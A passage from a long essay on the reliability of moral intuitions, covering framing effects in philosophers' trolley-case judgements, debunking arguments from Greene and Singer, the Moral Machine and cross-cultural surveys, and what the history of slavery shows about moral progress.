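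The order of the cases also seemed to influence which principles the philosophers endorsed. After presenting the cases, the researchers asked whether killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, which is roughly the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62 per cent of the philosophers who had read the switch case first said yes, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read the footbridge case first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. He suspects that many philosophers reach a verdict for reasons they are unaware of and then pick a principle to justify it.

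In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Everyone rated the switch case and either the footbridge case or a version of it in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely bad).

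| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Reading another case first moved the average rating of the switch case from mildly good to slightly bad. Half of the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their ratings just as much. The effect was also no smaller among participants who were familiar with trolley problems, who claimed expertise on them or who reported a settled opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent gave both cases the same rating when the switch case came first, compared with 56 per cent when it came second.

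The philosophers also judged versions of the disease problem. The gamble was chosen by 79 per cent when the descriptions mentioned deaths and 32 per cent when they mentioned people saved. The wording affected the other academics no more than the philosophers, with 83 and 43 per cent choosing the gamble. David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be rational, because people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, since experts on framing presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact.

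The 2012 results suggested that the order in which philosophers read the cases affected whether they went on to accept the doctrine of double effect. This effect did not recur. This time 59 per cent accepted the doctrine after reading the switch case first, and 62 per cent after reading it second. It may be reasonable to judge a case differently after comparing it with another, as Thomson did when she changed her mind about the switch case. But people who have read both cases have made the same comparison, so the order should not affect their final views. The ratings are weaker evidence than the 2012 result that it does, because people who read the switch case first rated it before they had anything to compare it with.

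The order in which philosophers met the trolley cases may have affected their judgements about them. In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, Michael Otsuka points out that philosophers met Thomson's loop case after her switch case, which may be why so many of them would turn the trolley in both. He showed students who had not yet seen the switch case the footbridge case and then a looping case, and a majority of those willing to answer said that turning the trolley was wrong. Ezio Di Nucci reports there that people who first read Thomson's later case, in which the passer-by could sacrifice himself, no longer tended to think that an ordinary passer-by may throw the switch.

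In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, on the website Daily Nous, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann suggest that the appeal to expertise may only have postponed the problem for philosophers, since experts are fairly easy to test too. They studied five familiar biases and found that expert ethicists were still subject to some of them, though in some cases slightly less than laypeople. This advantage is much smaller than the appeal to expertise requires.

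### How often a frame changes a verdict

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the 2021 meta-analysis, argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to justify belief without further support. Demaree-Cotton replies that we need to know how often framing determines a verdict, not just that it has some influence. Framing determines a verdict when the person would have given an incompatible one had only the frame been different.

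Demaree-Cotton illustrates her method with a study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which Nick sells Kathy a car and lies about a defect. Participants judged versions in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who started with the stranger, 88 per cent judged the lie worse if Kathy was a friend, compared with 66 per cent of those who started with the friend. Demaree-Cotton takes the difference, 22 per cent, as the chance that the order determined a given person's judgement. After applying the same method to many studies, she concluded that roughly 80 per cent of judgements would stay the same if the case were framed differently.

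McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their minds. The 22-point difference in Nick's case could arise if 22 per cent of people would change their judgement in one direction and nobody in the other. It could also arise if 34 per cent would change in one direction and 12 per cent in the other, a total of 46 per cent. Demaree-Cotton's figure is therefore a minimum.

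A better method is to show the same people both versions of a case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the argument that some moral judgements are unreliable. Even this method may miss some changes, since people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it.

Suppose that 22 per cent of people really would change their judgement with the order of the cases, and that each order is equally common. Everyone who would change is wrong under one order, so at least 11 per cent of all the judgements are mistaken. The other 78 per cent might all be right or all be wrong. Eleven per cent is far below the 45 per cent that Sinnott-Armstrong gives as an example of too much error, but the same judgement may also depend on wording and language, and each can add errors. Joshua May has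 argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and in small ways. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if he were right. How much error we can accept depends on what is at stake. A one-in-ten chance of error may be tolerable in judging a white lie but not in deciding whether to let someone die.

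Framing can also change how strongly someone holds a verdict without changing the verdict. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that this is a problem in its own right. It is serious for anyone who wants to resolve a conflict between judgements by giving up the one they are least sure of. In the population theorem, a small difference in confidence determined which condition to drop, and a change of wording might produce a difference of that size.

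### Choices with apparently real victims

Another test of a stated verdict is whether people act on it. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) placed participants in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The participants believed that a machine would give the five mice a painful shock unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock. Of the participants facing the cages, 84 per cent pressed the button. In another group, who only read about the situation, 66 per cent said they would press it. People's answers to a set of standard trolley-style dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

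This counts against using such dilemmas to predict behaviour, at least in cases involving mice, but it less clearly counts against the verdicts. Someone may press the button and think afterwards that it was wrong, just as people break promises that they think they ought to keep. Real choices also put people under pressure and may give them something to gain, and Rawls wanted to exclude judgements made under either condition. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) let volunteers give up money to spare another person electric shocks. The volunteers kept much more of it than people who only imagined the choice said they would. Few people would conclude that keeping more money was the better moral judgement.

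### From the cause of a judgement to its unreliability

Framing experiments rely on the moral premise that the wording of a case cannot make an act wrong, which almost nobody disputes. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer have used psychology to reach more ambitious conclusions, which need premises that are easier to dispute.

In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. According to Tersman's summary in *Fresh Air?* (2007), the footbridge case activated areas associated with emotion, while the switch case activated areas associated with reasoning. Greene developed these findings into a *dual-process* theory, comparing the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. In his view, a quick emotional reaction typically produces the verdict that we must not harm one person to save others, and slower, controlled reasoning typically produces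 the consequentialist verdict.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. Greene's group found that people who approved of acts like pushing the man took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that a few dilemmas accounted for the difference. If Greene is right, people who are tired, distracted or in a hurry should also give fewer consequentialist verdicts. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined the published experiments on this and found an overall effect in the direction Greene predicts, but it was too small to rule out chance.

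Singer added an evolutionary explanation in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). For most of human history, people killed each other at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we evolved a strong aversion to such acts. We did not evolve a similar aversion to killing someone by throwing a switch. Singer argued that whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago makes no moral difference, so our different reactions to the two cases are no reason to reject a theory, such as utilitarianism, that treats them alike.

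Tersman points out a gap in this argument. What causes a belief is usually different from what makes it true. A girl may believe that the earth is round because she learned it at school, but her schooling doesn't make it round. Similarly, our evolutionary past might explain why we condemn the push, while something else makes the push wrong.

Singer therefore needs a further premise. Tersman suggests that a belief is not evidence if we can explain why people hold it without assuming that it is true. He calls such an explanation a *debunking explanation* and compares it to a reason for doubting a witness. The widow of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme picked out a suspect in a line-up, but she had already heard that the suspect was an alcoholic, and only one man in the line-up looked like one, so she might have picked him whether or not he was guilty. A court of appeal acquitted him because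 her testimony could not support a conviction.

In a later paper, from 2014, Greene relies on a different premise. *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, a set of lecture notes, reconstructs an argument based on that paper:

1. Our intuitive judgements depend on fast mental processes.
2. These processes give up accuracy for speed, so they work well enough in familiar situations but will go wrong in some unfamiliar ones.
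3. Reflective equilibrium fits principles to these judgements and extends them to all cases.
4. So reflective equilibrium will predictably lead us to some false principles.

The notes compare fast moral judgement to Aristotelian physics, which describes everyday motion tolerably well but fails elsewhere. The second step of the argument infers from the cause of a judgement that it is unreliable, but Peter Railton has argued that fast responses come from a flexible learning system and need not fail in new situations. It is also hard to decide which situations are unfamiliar. Few of us have stood on a footbridge above a runaway trolley, but people have often had to decide whether to sacrifice one person for others. The notes acknowledge that we cannot yet say much about which cases fast processes will get wrong.

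### The moral premise

Selim Berker objected in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that these arguments do not depend on the brain scans. To discount the verdict on the footbridge, Greene has to claim that it responds to some feature of the case, such as how close the killer is to his victim, and that this feature is morally irrelevant. The second claim is a moral one, which brain scans cannot establish. If we already know that closeness is morally irrelevant, we should discount verdicts that depend on it, whichever part of the brain produces them.

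A defender of Greene can answer that we often do not know which features our verdicts depend on, and that we can find out by experiment. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, for example, the average rating was 5.3 for the push, 4.5 for the trapdoor and 3.7 for the switch. Almost everyone agrees that dropping a man in front of a trolley by pulling a lever is no better than pushing him with your hands. Yet replacing the push with a trapdoor halved the gap between the footbridge and the switch. Kamm's verdict did not change when she made a similar substitution, but her reaction was evidently not typical.

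However, half the gap remains when nobody touches the victim. To dismiss that half as well, we would have to claim that it makes no moral difference whether a man's body is the means of stopping the trolley. Kantians and utilitarians disagree about that, so a psychologist who assumed the utilitarian answer would be begging the question.

Stability does not favour Singer's conclusion either. He wants to discard the verdict on the push and keep the verdict on the switch, but in the 2015 study the order of the cases changed the average rating of the push by 0.3 points and of the switch by a full point. Discarding the less stable verdict would mean discarding the verdict that throwing the switch is permissible. That would not be a good argument against throwing it, since people can be firmly and consistently wrong, as slave owners were.

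### Whether any intuition survives

Tersman considers two ways to use Greene's findings against intuitions, one of which treats emotion as a distorting factor. He doubts that emotion always distorts, because we may need empathy to see which interests are at stake. Even if it does, he argues, this doesn't defeat reflective equilibrium, because people who use that method test theories only against considered judgements. If we discover a new distorting influence, we can stop counting the judgements that depend on it as considered.

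The other way is to rely on debunking explanations. Tersman finds this more promising but thinks it would also undermine judgements that Singer himself relies on. These are the judgement that five deaths are worse than one and Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good matters no more than another's. Singer calls them rational intuitions and thinks that evolution did not produce them, but Tersman argues that they could be explained without assuming that they are true. One possible explanation is that Christianity taught people to love those outside their own family and nation, which helped it to spread in an empire of many peoples, and that Sidgwick grew up in a culture it had shaped. Another possible explanation is that people start from a natural aversion to their own pain, look for a relevant difference between themselves and others, and fail to find one. A clever person who believes in angels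 can reason about how many fit on the point of a needle, so the fact that Sidgwick reasoned his way to the axiom does not protect it from debunking either.

If debunking works at all, it seems to leave utilitarianism with no more support than its rivals. Tersman thinks that we can avoid general scepticism only by explaining how moral facts influence our judgements, as physicists can explain how the surface of a red object leads us to believe that it is red. He doubts that anyone can give such an explanation for moral facts. But his argument is strongest against the view that moral facts are independent of us. If whether an act is wrong depends partly on how suitable people respond to it, explaining their response does not show that the response is unrelated to the truth.

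### Giving less weight to intuitions that are open to bias

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008), a moral realist, tries to avoid both scepticism and uncritical trust in intuitions. He points out that biases push judgements in predictable directions. Evolution would favour judgements that helped our ancestors to reproduce, culture would favour those that support our own society's practices, and self-interest would favour those that benefit us. We can therefore distrust the intuitions that each bias would predict and rely more on the others. He also recommends looking for a large body of intuitions that fit together, rather than giving great weight to any single one.

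To show how coherence can help when most judgements are mistaken, Huemer imagines six witnesses to a robbery. Two independently report the same number plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the two who agree are almost certainly right, because they would be very unlikely to report the same wrong number by chance.

But two people who both call an act "forbidden" could easily agree by luck, because there are only a few possible verdicts on an act, compared with billions of possible number plates. Agreement over a long series of cases would be better evidence of reliability, unless the people shared a prejudice, as Kant's neighbours did. Coherence therefore cannot replace Huemer's rules for discounting biased judgements.

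Huemer thinks that judgements about particular cases are especially open to emotional and cultural bias. Very general principles avoid much of this bias, but people tend to accept them after considering only a few typical examples. Principles of middling generality, such as "adultery is wrong", can suffer from both problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar problem when they asked philosophers whether it is better or worse to harm one person face to face to help several. Of those who had just read the trapdoor case, 32 per cent said it was better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had just read the footbridge case.

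He gives most weight to what he calls *formal* intuitions, which constrain theories without evaluating anything in particular. One is the transitivity of "better than". Another is that if two acts are each wrong, it is wrong to do both. He uses a version of this second principle against the view that it can be wrong to harm one person for the somewhat greater benefit of another:

| Act | Effect on Ann | Effect on Bob |
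|---|---|---|
| First act | −1 | +2 |
| Second act | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

If each act is wrong because it harms somebody, then doing both would be wrong, although both people would be better off. Huemer does not claim that this refutes the view. A defender of the view could say, for instance, that the second act is no longer wrong once someone has done the first, since the two together leave nobody worse off.

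Huemer's method would also affect the dispute about the repugnant conclusion. He also counts as formal the intuition that a situation becomes better if we add something valuable and make nothing in it worse. This implies that population A+ is better than population A, which is the step that many people reject. Huemer describes such principles as products of rational reflection, but an average utilitarian will see this one as a false, substantive claim about value. So people who agree to trust formal intuitions more can still disagree about which intuitions are formal.

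### What a known error rate would do

Suppose we knew how often people judge a certain kind of case correctly, and we started out thinking that an act of that kind was equally likely to be permissible or forbidden. Our theory implies that the act is permissible, but people judge that it is forbidden. The table gives the chance that the theory's verdict is correct after one person judges the act forbidden, and after five people all do, if their errors are independent.

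| Chance that each judgement is correct | After one contrary judgement | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | less than 0.01% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A theory cannot be more probable than its verdict on a case, so even judgements that are right only 60 per cent of the time can count heavily against it if there are enough of them. Judgements with a moderate error rate are therefore still useful as evidence, though, as with any noisy data, we should be wary of complicating a theory to fit every one. Judgements that are right 50 per cent of the time carry no information, and if they are right less often than that, we should believe the opposite of what people say.

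Nobody knows which row applies to the surgeon or trolley cases. Researchers can measure how often doctors misdiagnose a disease by comparing their diagnoses with biopsy results, but no corresponding test shows whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. Framing experiments can reveal inconsistent judgements, which establish only a minimum error rate. As McDonald and colleagues note, psychological research can show that a way of forming moral judgements is unreliable, but showing that it is reliable would require knowing which judgements are correct.

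The last column of the table also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If all five share a bias, their agreement may be little better evidence than one person's judgement. Most moral philosophers learned about the trolley problem from the same few papers, and many probably read the cases in the same order.

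## Surveys across populations and the record of moral change

Agreement between people is better evidence when their upbringings have little in common. If students in Seoul and farmers in Nicaragua both condemn an act, a prejudice found in only one of those places cannot explain their agreement. Researchers have therefore asked people all over the world about the same imagined cases. History provides a harsher test, because we can take judgements that most respectable people once shared and ask which ethical theory those judgements would have supported.

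### Forty million choices about driverless cars

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016. It shows visitors cases in which a driverless car's brakes have failed and it will kill one of two groups, and they click on a picture of the outcome they prefer. In one case, the car can go straight on and hit three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. The site varied nine features of the cases, including how many people would die, how old they were and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million choices from 233 countries and territories.

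Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the groups differed in age, people spared the younger group about three times in four, 49 percentage points more often than the older one. They also tended to favour women, fit people and people of high social status, though less strongly. Among the nearly half a million visitors who answered questions about themselves, sex, age, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to these preferences and reversed none of them.

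Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also cared less about sparing humans over pets.

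A correlation between a moral judgement and local culture discredits the judgement only if we have some reason to think the culture distorts people's moral judgement. In countries with more economic inequality, people showed a stronger preference for sparing high-status people. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, we have good reason to distrust the preference for high-status people. People in individualistic cultures also showed a stronger preference for saving the greater number, but few philosophers would conclude from this that numbers do not matter.

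### What the buttons leave out

A visitor to the Moral Machine must choose one of two outcomes. A German government commission said in 2017 that driverless cars must not distinguish between people by age, but a visitor who agrees cannot record that opinion or choose to draw lots.

Suppose half of all visitors think the car must spare the young, and the other half think age is irrelevant and click at random. The young will be spared three times in four. We would get the same figure if three quarters of visitors thought the car must spare the young and one quarter thought it must spare the old, but opinion would be very different. In the first case, a theory that ignores age would have a lot of support, because half the visitors think age is irrelevant. We cannot tell from the choices alone which acts people consider required and which merely permitted, so the choices are not quite moral verdicts.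 This matters for the statistical models that researchers have since fitted to the data.

The visitors also selected themselves. Awad and colleagues say this group probably resembles people who are online, comfortable with technology and interested in driverless cars. Collecting forty million choices makes random error tiny but does not correct for self-selection.

### Trolleys in many countries

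The same website offered three of the standard trolley cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81 per cent would throw the switch, 72 per cent would turn the trolley onto Thomson's loop and 51 per cent would push the man off the footbridge. The percentages fell in this order in every country.

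This counts against the idea that only Western philosophy students see a difference between the switch and the footbridge. But people in two countries can both find the push worse than the switch even if most people in one would push and most in the other would not. Willingness to sacrifice one person varied a good deal, and was much higher in the United States than in China or Japan. Everyone Thomson had asked about the footbridge in the 1980s said that you must not push, whereas half of these participants would. That difference may reflect the sample, since of the roughly 20,000 participants who gave personal details, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32 and 73 per cent were college-educated. But the researchers also cite evidence that people have become steadily more willing to accept such sacrifices over recent decades.

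They found that fewer people endorse the sacrifice in countries where it is hard to make new friends. Earlier experiments had shown that people trust someone less if he would kill one to save five, so the researchers suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid saying they would do it, and may even find it unthinkable. If this explanation is right, the judgements of whole countries may partly fail Rawls's condition that a judge must not suffer for her decision, and an anonymous survey would not fully solve the problem.

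*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Hartanto and Tiong, 2022) reports a test, run at many sites, of which features of trolley cases affect people's judgements. In all three cultural clusters, people objected more when the killer used physical force. Earlier American research had suggested that force and intention interact, so that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. The evidence for this interaction was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters. The effect found in all three clusters is therefore the one that moral philosophers find hardest to defend, since hardly anyone thinks that pushing someone to their death is in itself worse than killing them by pulling a lever.

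Because the order of the three cases is universal, Awad and colleagues infer that it comes from basic mental processes rather than local norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they gave no evidence for this. Even if they are right about where the order comes from, that does not show that it is morally correct. Singer's evolutionary explanation of the footbridge verdict also predicts that people everywhere will share it. Surveys of many countries can reveal a local prejudice, but not one shared by the whole species.

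Online surveys also miss people who live in small traditional societies. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua gave fewer utilitarian answers than Canadians. Yet *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of utilitarian answers among subsistence farmers in Nicaragua. Two groups are too few to support a generalisation, but they are enough to show that not everyone outside modern cities rejects utilitarian answers.

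### Where philosophers divide

Philosophers have considered more of the arguments than most survey participants, and they still disagree about ethical theories. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 professional philosophers completed. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the rest gave some other answer.

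| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Type of theory | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Switch case | Switch 63%, don't switch 13% |
| Footbridge case | Push 22%, don't push 56% |
| Eating meat in ordinary circumstances | Permissible 48%, not permissible 45% |
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13% |
| Capital punishment | Permissible 18%, impermissible 75% |

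Deontologists hold that duties or rights can forbid an act even when it would do the most good, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The three traditions have roughly equal support among the philosophers surveyed, yet three quarters of them reject capital punishment. So people can agree about a case while disagreeing about the theory that explains it, as we would expect from Baumann's argument. The philosophers are almost evenly split, however, on eating meat.

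A philosopher's theory also does not reliably predict her verdicts. Consequentialism was favoured by 532 respondents, but only 382 said that one ought to push the man, so at least 150 of the consequentialists did not. Some may be rule-consequentialists, and others may prefer a consequentialised theory. On each trolley case, nearly a quarter of respondents gave neither of the two main answers, an option that visitors to the Moral Machine did not have.

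Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited to take this survey completed it, and almost half of those who did were American. Bourget and Chalmers invited philosophers outside six English-speaking countries only if they had published in English, and the survey included no questions from non-Western traditions. They do not claim that the majority view among philosophers is a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

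### What people once thought about slavery

A survey like the Moral Machine, run in 1720, could have included a case about buying a slave. The University Record (2014), announcing a lecture by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, notes that three hundred years ago people across the world considered slavery legal and moral. This fairly describes respectable opinion, though it overlooks the slaves themselves and a few Quakers in Pennsylvania who had protested against slavery in 1688. According to the Acton Institute, European and North American elites for centuries ignored the ethics of the Atlantic slave trade, excused it as a regrettable necessity or accepted it as a fact of life.

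Defenders of slavery did not need unusual moral principles. They and the abolitionists, who wanted to end it, argued from many of the same ones:

| Shared principle | What defenders concluded | What abolitionists concluded |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible has authority | It regulates slavery and tells slaves to obey | It condemns kidnapping and teaches that all nations are of one blood |
| Treat others as you would want them to treat you | A master must be as kind as he would want his own master to be | Nobody wants to be a slave, so nobody may enslave another |
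| Do not take what belongs to someone else | Freeing slaves robs their owners | Slavery robs people of their own labour |
| A war captive may lose his freedom | Traders were buying lawful captives | The trade itself was causing the wars and kidnappings |

Christian Ethics Today's *Learning the Lessons of Slavery* describes how preachers in the American South searched the Bible closely and defended slavery as an institution approved by God. They could also answer the second argument in the table by saying that the Golden Rule counts only wishes compatible with justice, since it does not oblige a judge to release a thief merely because the judge would want to go free in the thief's place. The two sides disagreed about whether a slave's wish for freedom was compatible with justice.

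Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, argues that arguments of this kind, including the Golden Rule, largely failed to persuade the defenders of slavery in the United States. She does not think reflective equilibrium would have done much better. White abolitionists and defenders of slavery shared many premises about authority, scripture and race, and a person who made his judgements fit those premises could easily end up approving of slavery. Rawls would have excluded the slave owners' judgements, but perhaps not those of a London clerk with a clear conscience and no money in the slave trade.

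In Britain, opinion changed quickly. John Newton, a deeply religious man, had captained slave ships and saw nothing wrong with it at the time. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which describes Anderson's lecture on British abolition, he came to look back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade. The movement produced pamphlets, poems, sermons and pictures, sent petitions to Parliament from all over the country, and organised a boycott of slave-grown sugar, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023). Enslaved people in the colonies resisted too. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and passed an act abolishing slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Even then it paid £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved, so the defenders' argument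 about property still had influence.

### Did abolition need new moral ideas?

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that moral progress seldom requires fundamentally new moral ideas. Instead, people understand ideas they already have, such as justice, more deeply and change their practices to match. On her view, many people in slave societies could have known better and chose not to. She calls this affected ignorance. *The Idea of Moral Progress*, published in First Things, similarly describes progress as the unfolding of moral wisdom people have already received. The Pennsylvania Quakers who protested against slavery in 1688 are good evidence for this, since they appealed to the Golden Rule a century before any mass movement against slavery.

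Anderson thinks the record was incomplete because powerful people seldom hear objections from those they have power over. They can also easily interpret a general principle so that it permits what they already do. On her account, it took conflict to change this, as petitions, boycotts and revolts forced people to attend to claims they had been able to ignore. Philip Kitcher, another pragmatist, holds that people often discover moral problems by listening to someone's complaint, and that societies can go for centuries without listening. British readers in 1789 could learn from the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, what a slave ship was like for the people in the hold, which they could not have learned by reflecting on the Golden Rule.

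A follower of Moody-Adams can reply that Equiano supplied new facts and that an old principle condemned them. That is partly right, but some readers already knew the facts, Newton better than almost anyone, and had not seen them as a reason to stop. The two views have different implications for testing theories. If Moody-Adams is right, the principles that people accepted in 1750 already implied that slavery was wrong, and a careful philosopher could have worked this out from the record while rejecting most of its verdicts about slaves. If Anderson is right, the record supported both sides about equally well, and no method of fitting principles to it would have settled the question.

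The Quakers' example shows that people could reach the right answer from the old principles, but not that those principles favoured it over the answer slavery's defenders gave. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains the rise of the British campaign in the late 1780s by the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. The Golden Rule had been available for many centuries by then, so it cannot explain why the campaign began when it did. But one or two countries are thin evidence for a general claim about which methods of moral reasoning work. The campaigners of the 1790s also used sermons and petitions together, so we cannot test what either would have achieved alone.

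### Whether we are making mistakes of the same kind

Nothing in the history of slavery suggests that such errors are over. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that our society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it. One is the inductive argument that most other societies have been, so ours probably is too. Williams points out that the Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice, unlike the barbarians. This was real progress, but they still owned slaves and crucified people, without realising how much they had left to learn.

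His other argument does not depend on history. Our practices could be terribly wrong in many ways, such as in how we treat animals, prisoners, distant poor people or future generations. Suppose there are twenty such possibilities, each independent of the others and with only a 5 per cent chance of being a grave error. The chance that at least one is a grave error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The figure will be lower if being right about one makes us more likely to be right about the others. But 5 per cent may be too low in some cases. In the 2020 survey, 45 per cent of philosophers thought that eating meat is ordinarily wrong, and most people eat meat.

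Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) calls it the height of arrogance to object that we may already understand morality completely, and points out that most of us are unsure how much to give to charity or how far to favour our friends over strangers. It is harder to dismiss the more modest objection that free newspapers, elections and a habit of listening to minorities make it easier for us to discover our mistakes. Yet Americans had newspapers and elections for generations before they abolished slavery, and neither helps much if the victims cannot vote or write.

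Another objection is that the inductive argument relies on the very judgements it calls into question. We count past societies as wrong by our own standards, and if our standards are unreliable, so is the count. But this objection does not show that our standards are reliable. Either we are right about slavery, and a confident, religious and well-educated society can still be gravely wrong, or we are wrong about it, and our own society is gravely wrong now. A relativist can escape this conclusion by holding that each society's morality is correct for that society. Williams assumes instead that there are moral truths, or something close to them, that a whole society can miss.

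Williams also gives us no way to tell which of our judgements are mistaken. If we become a little less confident in all of them, the theory that fits them best will usually still fit them best, although simpler theories will become somewhat more plausible, as in the example of twenty verdicts. To go further, we need a way to recognise the judgements that future generations will reject.

### Calling it progress without begging the question

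Almost everyone who calls abolition progress does so because they think slavery is wrong. But any history will look like progress to people who judge it by the moral views they hold at the end of it. Suppose a society has an answer to each of 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and each generation reverses 5 of its answers, chosen at random. On average, people today would agree with the society of twenty generations ago on 56 questions, the society of ten generations ago on 67, and their parents' generation on 95. This would look to them like steady progress towards the truth, even though the reversals were random.

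One answer is to judge a society by principles it already held. On Moody-Adams's view, Britain followed the Golden Rule better after abolition than before. This avoids using today's moral judgements as the standard, but defenders of slavery also claimed to follow the rule, and we have to rely on our own reading of it to say that they misread it.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging moral change by its process rather than its result. If people changed their norms because they had learned something, we have reason to think the new norms are better. In her account, people can learn by reducing their biases, for example by hearing from those they had ignored, or by trying a new way of living and seeing how it turns out. The random society would fail this test because its opinions changed for no reason.

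Emancipation in the West Indies was an experiment of the second kind. Planters had predicted that freed slaves would be violent and idle. The prediction of violence was false, as there was no massacre. The prediction of idleness is harder to assess. In Jamaica many freed people left the plantations to farm small plots of their own, and the island produced much less sugar. Planters saw this as a failure, but to people who had spent years cutting cane under the whip, being able to leave was much of the point of being free. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that such disputes over the terms of work were critical in shaping how people understood freedom, and that experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected helps to interpret them.

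This requirement is itself a moral one. In Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson says that she takes a broadly contractualist view of what we owe each other, and it is natural for a contractualist to want everyone affected to have a say. A believer in natural hierarchy would deny that slaves were entitled to one. So her test is not neutral between all moral views, though it assumes much less than that slavery is wrong. Eighteenth-century judges already thought that a court should hear both sides before it decides, and someone could accept that for any dispute without knowing what it would imply about slaves. A good change may also come about for bad reasons, such as a lost war or a fall in the price of sugar, and Anderson's method then gives us no grounds to call the change progress, even if it was.

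### Fitting a theory to one period

A record of 1,000 British moral verdicts from 1750 might include 50 about buying or keeping slaves, all of them approving. One theory forbids treating any person as property, and a second adds an exception for Africans. The score that Forster and Sober defend deducts one point from the second theory for the exception. But the second theory gains about 110 points by matching the 50 verdicts if one verdict in ten is mistaken, and about 20 even if four in ten are. It therefore scores much better than the first, and more verdicts from the same people would only strengthen the case for it, just as asking more of Kant's neighbours would have added support for the view that wives are inferior. The same problem would arise with a language model trained only on texts from 1750.

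We could add verdicts from other periods, but people have approved of slavery for most of recorded history, so a simple majority might well restore the exception. Giving recent verdicts more weight would be reasonable if people have been learning, but arbitrary if their opinions have only drifted, so we would first have to settle whether there has been moral progress. A theory fitted to today's verdicts alone avoids this problem only by assuming that today is not like 1750. If Williams is right, such a theory probably contains at least one exception that our descendants will find as shocking as the one for slavery.

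All 50 of the imagined verdicts come from free people. In Jamaica in the late eighteenth century, slaves outnumbered white people by roughly ten to one, and a survey of everyone on the island might have produced the opposite result. Few slaves could write, and hardly any could publish. The surviving evidence of their views is mostly indirect, such as the advertisements that owners placed for runaways and the records of trials that followed revolts. These show that people wanted to be free, which is not quite the same as judging slavery to be wrong. After buying his freedom, Equiano helped to choose slaves for a plantation in Central America, and only later campaigned against the trade. We know that he changed his mind because he wrote about it, but nearly everyone else carried on the slave ships is recorded at most as a number in a ledger.

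Present-day records have similar gaps. The trolley study covered 42 countries, none of them in Africa, and people without internet access could not take part in the Moral Machine.

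## Statistical models fitted to moral choices

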